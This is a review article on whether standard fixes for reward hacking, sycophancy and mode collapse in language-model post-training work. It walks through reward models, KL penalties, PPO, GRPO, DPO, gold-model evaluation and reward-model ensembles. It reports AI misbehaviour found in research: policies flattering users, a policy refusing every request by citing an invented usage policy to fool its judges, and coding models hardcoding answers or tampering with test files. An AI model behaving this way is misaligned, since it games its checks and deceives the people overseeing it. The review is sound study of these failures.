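# Do the usual fixes for reward hacking, sycophancy and mode collapse work? A review of the evidence

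## Post-training, three ways it fails, and the fixes usually named

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions. All the training that follows is called post-training, and it turns the model into an assistant.

Post-training also produces faults, three of which have standard names. Reward hacking is earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when accuracy or good advice calls for something else. Mode collapse is a large loss of variety in the model's responses. Textbooks, surveys and tutorials name one or two remedies for each fault, and the same few recur. Most change the reward or the data, and one limits how much training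 can change the model.

### From text predictor to reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also called the RLHF Book, shows what post-training changes by comparing how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before any post-training, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

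Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and keep training the model to predict text, but compute the loss only on the responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for the field, used about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

The next stage needs judgements of which response is better, and these are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with his book, Lambert gives two models the same request, a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and asks which poem is better. The prompt, the two poems and a record of the winner make up one preference pair. It matters whose preference the pair records, and the overview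 *Large Language Models* (2026) lists the narrow pool of labellers as a limitation of the InstructGPT work.

Developers then fit a reward model to many such pairs. This is usually the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to the annotators' choices. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b as

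P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) over all pairs in which a won. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the probabilities. This matters when combining the scores of several reward models.

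Reward models match human preferences only loosely. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters on human preferences about summaries and chat replies. On pairs held back from training, the models picked the one people preferred between 66% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model's output is therefore a proxy for the quality people care about, and researchers call it the proxy reward.

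### Rewards from checks and from judge models

Some tasks need no reward model. If a maths problem has a known answer, or a program has unit tests, a few lines of code can compute a verifiable reward, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Tülu 3 used verifiable rewards in a short final stage with about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale training on verifiable rewards a central part of training R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and returned to supervised fine-tuning afterwards, so the order of the stages is no longer fixed.

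*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reward that checks only the final answer ignores the steps that led to it, so it can still be given for lucky guesses and invented reasoning.

A judge model is a language model that grades responses according to written instructions. It falls between a learned reward model and a unit test. It may compare two responses or mark each criterion in a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, as met or unmet. Developers use judges where no program can check the answer but an expert could say what a good one contains. For example, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, using other language models as graders.

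### KL divergence and the penalised objective

Whatever the source of the reward, developers often want to limit how far training moves the model while it chases that reward. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares the model in training, called the policy and written π, with a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. In words: draw responses from the policy, note for each how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference, and average the logarithm of that ratio. As a formula, with the sum running over all possible responses y,

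KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, "heads" and "tails". The reference gives each with probability 0.5, and after training the policy gives "heads" with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A policy that always answers "heads" has lost all variety on this prompt, but its divergence from the reference is only 0.69 nats. Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result, which becomes 0.51 nats in the first example.

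Nobody can sum over all possible texts. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that training code instead samples responses from the policy, scores the same tokens under both models and takes the difference of the log-probabilities.

The KL penalty puts this quantity into the training goal. The policy should maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of each nat. A large β holds the policy close to the reference; a small one lets it go further for reward. This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

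### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n

Real training only approximates that solution, and there are several ways to do it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind the early chat models. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a second network, the value function, predicts the score. The advantage is the difference between the outcome and this prediction. The update makes tokens more probable when their advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. PPO also clips its updates, so that once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, the gradient for that token drops to zero. Clipping limits each update relative to a recent version of the policy, but many small updates can still take the policy far from the reference model, and the KL penalty measures that total distance.

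Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function, which is typically another network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question from the policy, 64 in its experiments. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the rest about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question. PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, weighted by β = 0.04 in the *DeepSeekMath* runs.

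Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the exact solution above. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on preference pairs:

−log σ( β · log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) − β · log( π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x) ) ).

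DPO training raises the probability of the winner a relative to the loser b, measured against the reference model. It needs no separate reward model and no new responses, so fixes that replace the reward model or use several cannot be applied to plain DPO unless someone uses reward models to label the pairs.

In best-of-n, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. This changes no weights, but it still shifts the distribution of what users see by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16. Researchers like best-of-n for experiments because it lets them optimize against a reward model without a training run.

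### The three failures

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve its intended purpose. The crudest cases are easy to spot, such as a reply that only repeats the word "JavaScript", which Lambert's *Lecture 9* lists among the signs of an overoptimized chat model. More often the response looks reasonable. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded reply that never addresses the request, yet every one of their reward models scored it as good. Programmatic rewards can fail too. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training with verifiable rewards on one or a few GPUs, reports a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When measurements show the proxy reward still rising as true quality declines, the pattern is called overoptimization.

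The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later. When a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this incredibly powerful and said the user was "claiming not just connection to God but identity as God." According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it overpowered the main rewards in training. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but no test before release measured sycophancy.

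Mode collapse is visible only when several responses are compared. If someone asks a model for the goldfish poem ten times, they might get ten near-copies, each opening with a little goldfish, bright and bold. Any one of them may be a good poem, but the set lacks variety. That is a problem only when a prompt has many acceptable answers, which 7 × 8 does not.

These failures overlap but are not the same. Wang and colleagues class sycophancy as a kind of reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a surface trait that tends to earn approval. That fits the GPT-4o case. When annotators or users reward agreement, a reward model learns to score agreement highly, and optimisation makes the policy agree more. In one sense the reward model has made no error, since it correctly predicts what raters like, but what they like differs from what would serve them. A model could also learn flattery without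 any reward to hack, by imitating flattering examples in supervised fine-tuning.

Mode collapse can occur even when the reward is right. Suppose the reference model writes two goldfish poems equally often, and a flawless reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. By the exact solution above, the better poem should appear 73% of the time at β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.01. With no penalty, it should always appear. If the two poems tied, the penalised objective would keep the even split, but without a penalty every split gets the same reward, so the policy could drop either poem. Mode collapse can also occur together with reward hacking, as when a policy finds a format that scores well and uses it everywhere. Eisenstein and colleagues found that assistants they had tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

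### The fixes usually named

One proposed fix for reward hacking is a reward model ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues call it a "natural mitigation", on the assumption that different models make different errors. The KL penalty is older. *DeepSeekMath* calls it the standard approach to over-optimisation of a reward model, and Lambert calls it the main tool in practice, although he adds in a later lecture that many recent recipes with verifiable rewards leave it out. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty also prevents mode collapse. Principle-based feedback replaces the annotator's overall impression with a model that judges or revises responses by written principles. Rubrics work similarly, but with criteria for each prompt. The table lists the claims as their proponents make them.

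| Fix | Target | Claimed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model ensemble | Reward hacking | Different reward models err on different responses. A cautious combination, such as the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, pulls down a score that only some members inflate. |
| KL penalty | Reward hacking | The policy stays near the responses on which the reward model learned to judge, where its scores are more reliable. |
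| Rubrics and other written criteria | Reward hacking | Separate, explicit criteria leave less room for length, tone or formatting to pass for quality. |
| Principle-based feedback | Sycophancy | A judge that follows a written principle, such as putting accuracy before agreement, does not pass on the raters' liking for agreement. |
| Instructions in the prompt | Sycophancy | The model reads a direct request for candour when it answers, with no further training. |
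| KL penalty | Mode collapse | The reference model still gives varied responses, and the penalty makes it costly to abandon them. |
| Varied prompts | Mode collapse | A wider range of prompts in training, or of wordings in use, draws out a wider range of responses. |

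## What a study must show before a fix counts as working

Every claim in that table is about what happens to a model's responses. The proxy reward cannot settle such a claim, because it rises in successful training and in reward hacking alike. A study of a fix needs a second measure and a fair comparison. A reader can check for both with five questions:

- Who or what measured true quality: people, a gold reward model (a larger reward model that stands in for them), a judge model or a verifiable check? Could that measure share the proxy's errors?
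- Did the study compare methods at equal optimisation, that is, after pushing equally hard on the reward?
- Did the researchers tune the baseline without the fix as carefully as the version with it?
- Did the fix remove the failure, delay it or move it elsewhere?
- What did it cost in quality?

### The gold reward model and its curves

People are the obvious judges of true quality, but tracking it through dozens of training runs takes more ratings than most researchers can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project.

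Gao and colleagues used the gold model to score pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair the winner, which gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held back a tenth of these for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, with the KL penalty switched off except in one separate test. They scored the resulting responses with the gold model but did not use those scores to choose or reward responses.

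Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the initial policy. The constants α and β are fitted to each curve, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty's weight. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later declines. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality began to fall only after more optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

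Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for one more point of proxy reward would still raise true quality by half a point on average, so quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, on which its scores stop tracking quality.

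The method treats the gold model as right by definition, which limits what it can show about any fix. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers make the gold model much larger than the proxy because real preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. This gap in size can imitate a proxy that is too simple, but not raters who make mistakes. If people reward flattery and the gold model has learned to do the same, a flattering policy will score well and the experiment will record no failure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people, and that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively.

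However, the rise and fall does occur with human raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained policies at a range of KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

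### Equal optimisation: a worked example

This example uses the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration rather than taken from an experiment. The best-of-n formula given earlier gives the divergence for each n.

| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.90 | 0.80 |
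| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gold reward peaks at 1.0, when the divergence is 4 nats, and has dropped to about 0.80 by n = 12,500.

A "fix" that discards candidates at random before the reward model picks one would correct no error, but it could still appear to work. If it cut 12,500 candidates to 147, gold reward would rise from 0.80 to 1.00. A study that compared only these two numbers would report a 25% gain, although the baseline would also score 1.00 with only 147 responses. If the same fix cut 147 candidates to 8, it would seem to do harm.

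In a training run, anything that slows the policy down can have this effect, such as a lower learning rate or a reward with a smaller range. A fix that works changes the curve. If it cut β from 0.25 to 0.20, the peak would rise to 1.25, at 6.25 nats, and the baseline could not reach that peak at any n. The best evidence is therefore the whole curve for both methods, while one point from each at the same divergence is weaker evidence.

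Comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the initial policy is fair only when they were optimized with the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. The two methods looked far more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

The ranking of real runs can also depend on whether one compares peak or final scores. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using DPO on fresh pairs of stories that a judge model had ranked. A separate gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the results in Elo points, which are computed from wins in pairwise comparisons. One test compared a judge trained for the task with the same model off the shelf, both of which reasoned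 before each verdict. The trained judge's policy had the higher peak, 803 points, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542. Which result matters depends on whether the developer can tell when to stop training, which a comparison of peaks assumes.

### The choice of evaluator can reverse the result

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest warning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges hacked the reward in the usual way, getting high scores from the training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Policies trained against the reasoning judges got high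 scores from both.

Despite those numbers, letting the judge reason did not cure reward hacking. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 is the judge, a policy built on the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. But when the researchers inspected about 100 of the policy's outputs, every one refused the request, cited an invented usage policy that banned exactly that request, and added a note approving the refusal. Describing this trick in the gold judge's instructions did not help the judge detect it.

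Three evaluators had made the same wrong judgment. This is also active manipulation, which Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to attempt, so their smooth curves may not apply to current models trained against judges.

Agreement among models is weak evidence because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of judges,

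n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss on a different task. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set.

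Shared errors also inflate some models' scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. A reader should therefore check whether the training reward and the evaluator come from the same model family.

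In the story-writing study by Raychev and colleagues, the main finding is that judges trained to answer at once produced better policies than judges trained to reason first, in seven of eight settings. The gold judge also answers at once, and every model involved is a Qwen3. When a larger Qwen3 model compared outputs from two of the settings, it preferred those from policies trained with the answer-at-once judges in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%), which is compatible with no difference.

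A second evaluator often confirms the direction of a result but changes its size. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority verdict of four judge models favoured the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the base policy in 13.3%. Human annotators favoured the trained policy in 50.7% and the base policy in 8.7%, with many more ties. The annotators were not experts and the sample was small, but agreement from a second evaluator still makes a claim more credible.

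Human ratings also need care. The labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* preferred the trained models' summaries, which were also longer. Controlling for length reduced that preference by about five percentage points, but labelers still preferred the largest model's summaries to the reference summaries about 65% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that when raters disagree on items, merging their labels into one can make a judge model appear to match or surpass people on those items.

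Most studies will go on using judge models, so it matters how well each study validates its judge. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) did this well. Its three authors rated 150 responses without seeing the judge's scores or which model had written each response. The judge's agreement with them was 0.786, where 1 is perfect, close to their 0.807 agreement with one another. They concluded that the judge could track changes during training, but did not conclude that its absolute scores were right.

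A judge must also be validated for the way it will be used. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a GPT-5 judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores over 5,000 prompts. Much of that correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good answers. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. When the judge had to pick the best of four responses, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have. The overall correlation may be adequate for ranking whole systems across many prompts, but it is weak evidence of how well a judge can choose among responses to a single prompt.

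### The baseline, the remaining failures and the cost

Weak baselines make fixes look better than they are. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested published methods for improving mathematical reasoning under one standard procedure. For small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, most of the reported gains from reinforcement learning fell within the variation between random seeds. Changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, moved some scores by up to 15 percentage points. The paper did not study reward hacking, but a study of a fix can go wrong in the same way if researchers tune their own method but leave the baseline at its default settings.

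The baseline should also have the same preference data as the fix, because if a fix brings extra labels, part of its benefit may come from them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward grew roughly with √(log M). The paper's theory treats the rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under that assumption, a policy that moves K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), and the amount of preference data sets a second ceiling that grows like √(log M). Moving further than the data can support adds risk without adding reward. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses,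 and the paper leaves human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

A lower failure rate at the end of a short training run may only mean that the failure has not happened yet. In experiments by Liu and colleagues with judges that scored without reasoning, policies trained against larger judges reached higher peak performance and began hacking later, but all of them were hacking severely by the end. If the runs had stopped halfway, larger judges could have looked like a solution.

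Totals can also hide a change in the kind of failure. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested written rules for coding models together with a channel for reporting faulty tasks. Across eight models, the combination cut hacking from 23.6% of episodes to 5.3%. But in the condition that shows the rules' effect, hardcoding of expected answers fell from 50 cases to 12, while tampering with test files fell only from 35 to 23. Tampering became the main remaining problem, so a developer who cares most about it should expect a much smaller reduction than the headline figure.

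A model that does nothing never hacks, so a study must report useful work alongside failures. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports both for a set of changes that closed loopholes in the test environment. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), four interventions all brought hacking below 20%, but some preserved real performance better than others. Penalties for detected hacks let real performance keep improving more than inoculation prompting did, though the two would look about equally good on hacking rate alone. Inoculation prompting tells the model to exploit the loophole during training and removes that instruction afterwards.

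A fix may also do harm that the study's main measure does not detect. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy began with the same line. The gold judge compared stories in pairs, so it could not penalise a lack of variety across the whole set.

### Grades of evidence

The verdicts below use five grades. A test is adequate here if it changes only the fix, measures the outcome with something other than the training reward, and compares methods at similar levels of optimisation.

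- Shown in several settings: adequate tests by at least two research groups, on different models or tasks, found the benefit, and at least one of them did not rely on a model's judgement.
- Shown in one setting: an adequate test found the benefit, but the support is confined to one group's set-up or to model evaluators.
- Mixed: adequate tests disagree, or the benefit disappears under a second evaluator.
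- Contradicted: adequate tests looked for the benefit and found none, or found harm, and no adequate test found it.
- Untested: nobody has run an adequate test, however often guides repeat the claim.

Each grade applies to a single claim about how one fix affects one failure under the conditions tested. A fix can get different grades for different failures, as the KL penalty might for reward hacking and mode collapse. The grade doesn't reflect how large the benefit is or what drawbacks the fix has, so the reader has to weigh those separately.

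## Several reward models against reward hacking

An ensemble can discount an inflated score only if its members make different mistakes, so that a reply overrated by one model gets ordinary scores from the others. Much of the research on ensembles therefore measures how different those mistakes are.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose several reward models score the same response. Developers usually combine the scores by one of four rules:

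- the mean;
- the median, which is the middle score when they are put in order;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean and λ sets the price of disagreement.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues call the minimum "worst-case optimization" and the penalised mean "uncertainty-weighted optimization". Later papers often use these names. The table applies the rules to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

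| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, but overrated by one model | 5.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.61 |
| Good | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Verbose and unhelpful | 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.49 |

The mean ranks the bad response above the good one because a single score of 5.0 outweighs four low ones. The other three rules rank the good response higher. None of them helps with the verbose response, which all five models overrate. If every model scores one response above another, the mean, the median and the minimum will also rank it higher. The variance penalty could reverse the order, but only if the scores varied more for the higher-scoring response.

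A cautious rule can also reject a response that most of the models prefer. Suppose a fourth response scores 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 0.5. Four models rate it about twice as high as the good response, but it loses under the minimum because its lowest score is 0.5 and the good response's is 0.8. It wins under the other three rules.

The Bradley-Terry formula determines only the gaps between a model's scores for responses to the same prompt, so all of one model's scores for that prompt may be, say, three points lower than the other models'. This does not change which response has the highest mean score, but an ensemble that takes the minimum will nearly always use that one model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

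The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the scores. If all the scores in the table doubled, the means would double but the variances would quadruple, so λ = 0.5 would penalise disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtracted the standard deviation, which would only double. A value of λ copied from another study may therefore be far too strong or too weak.

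### Does disagreement reveal errors?

The variance penalty assumes that reward models disagree most where they are most wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this assumption in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, with discouraging results, before anyone had tried ensembles against reward hacking in language models.

Gleave and Irving built each ensemble from one pretrained language model. They gave each member a newly initialised final layer and trained it on its own random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. They first used disagreement between members to decide which 4,096 comparisons to label, on the theory that training on the most disputed ones would improve a reward model the most. Reward models trained on those comparisons were no more accurate than models trained on a random selection.

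To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels sampled from another model's predictions, so they knew the true probability of each preference. Then they compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model were too similar.

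The study trained no policy, so it did not test reward hacking. It measured disagreement on summaries from an existing dataset, but reward models disagree more about the output of a policy optimised against one of them, and an ensemble has to be useful on that output.

### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

Coste and colleagues were the first to study whether ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization in language models, using the gold-model method described in the previous section. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences.

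The gold model labelled pairs of responses to about 46,000 instructions. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

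In best-of-n, they went up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. The plain mean did overoptimize when labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. (The abstract says 70%.)

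A reward scale has no natural zero, so a percentage gain such as 75% has no fixed meaning. An appendix gives win rates, which are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice above a single model's choice for about 58% of prompts under all three rules (57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty). So at the largest n, most of the benefit came from averaging, and the more cautious minimum and variance penalty added little. With the largest reward models, the win rates were higher but still close together, at 72.3% for the mean and 73.8% for the variance penalty.

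The result with clean labels is also weaker than it seems. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n sampling without label noise, so there was little for an ensemble to prevent.

Penalising disagreement between the reward models mattered more in PPO. With the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate over single models was 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance penalty. With the smallest reward models, it was 50.8% for the mean, hardly better than chance, and 59.0% for the variance penalty. The mean may have done worse because the policy moved towards responses that only some of the five models rated highly. When the policy trained on the mean with noisy labels, the variance among the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold, but it grew by only about 20% under the variance penalty.

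Without a KL penalty, neither cautious rule kept gold scores from falling late in PPO training. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the fall without a visible loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The main comparison was fair to the baseline because the researchers chose the best KL weight separately for each method. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable.

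Increasing the ensemble from three reward models to four gave a noticeable improvement, while adding a fifth changed little in most cases. Loss on held-out preference pairs did not predict which single reward model would fail, so a developer who trains only one can't use that loss to tell whether it is safe. In one set of five, the model with the worst loss showed no overoptimization, while some with lower losses did.

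In the appendix's sample answers, the ensembles removed repetition, a symptom of overoptimization, but the small model still made up facts. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The two policies trained with cautious ensembles wrote varied, readable answers, but one put the airport about 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles. The airport is about 14 miles from the city centre.

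### Different pretraining and human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. From these they could build ensembles of five models that shared a pretraining seed or five that each had a different one.

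The three tasks were TL;DR, in which the policy summarises Reddit posts; Helpfulness, in which it replies as an assistant; and XSum/NLI, in which it summarises news articles. The reward models for the first two learned from human preferences. For XSum/NLI, a model trained to detect whether one text follows from another rewards summaries that are consistent with the article.

The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data, typically varying by less than one percentage point, but they often disagreed about which of many responses was best. Given the same 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models with shared pretraining ranked the same one highest 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two models with different pretraining. Models with shared pretraining also overrated one another's choices. This supports the idea that much of a reward model's error comes from its pretraining.

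The table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the policy before optimisation, according to a larger reward model. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| Reward model | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One 770M model | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five 770M models, different pretraining | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One 3B model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five 3B models, shared pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
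| Five 3B models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, ensembling 3B models with different fine-tuning seeds raised the win rate by 2 points, and ensembling 3B models with different pretraining seeds raised it by almost 5. The rule for combining their scores mattered less. For the 3B ensemble with different pretraining seeds, the mean did best, at 90.0%, and the minimum did worst, at 88.3%. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller models on TL;DR.

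A developer with a fixed budget can also use the table to compare an ensemble with a single larger model. Five 770M models take more computation to run than one 3B model, but they did no better on TL;DR and were 1.3 points ahead on Helpfulness. At the next size down, five 220M models won 72.1% of the TL;DR comparisons, against 79.2% for one 770M model. Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles take less computation because a larger reward model has to be pretrained, but this holds only for ensembles whose members share their pretraining, and those gave the smaller gain here.

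In reinforcement learning, how much an ensemble helped depended on the KL penalty. With 770M reward models on TL;DR and a KL weight of 0.01, the policy trained on a single model averaged 1.43 on the larger evaluator, and the policy trained on an ensemble with different pretraining averaged 2.04. At a weight of 0.3, they scored about the same (−0.39 and −0.38). With the smallest reward models, a weight of 0.01 was too weak for either policy. The single-model policy scored −1.78 and the ensemble policy −0.82. Raising the weight to 0.1 brought both to about −0.4, so tuning the KL weight helped more than adding four reward models.

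The evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those comparisons. Ensembles again beat single reward models on both tasks. But the policies trained by reinforcement learning showed more reward hacking under this evaluation, and their win rates fell as they moved further from their starting point.

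### The hacks every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the policies' output and looked for changes no one had asked for. They found five and tracked each through training, using 770M reward models and the mean of an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

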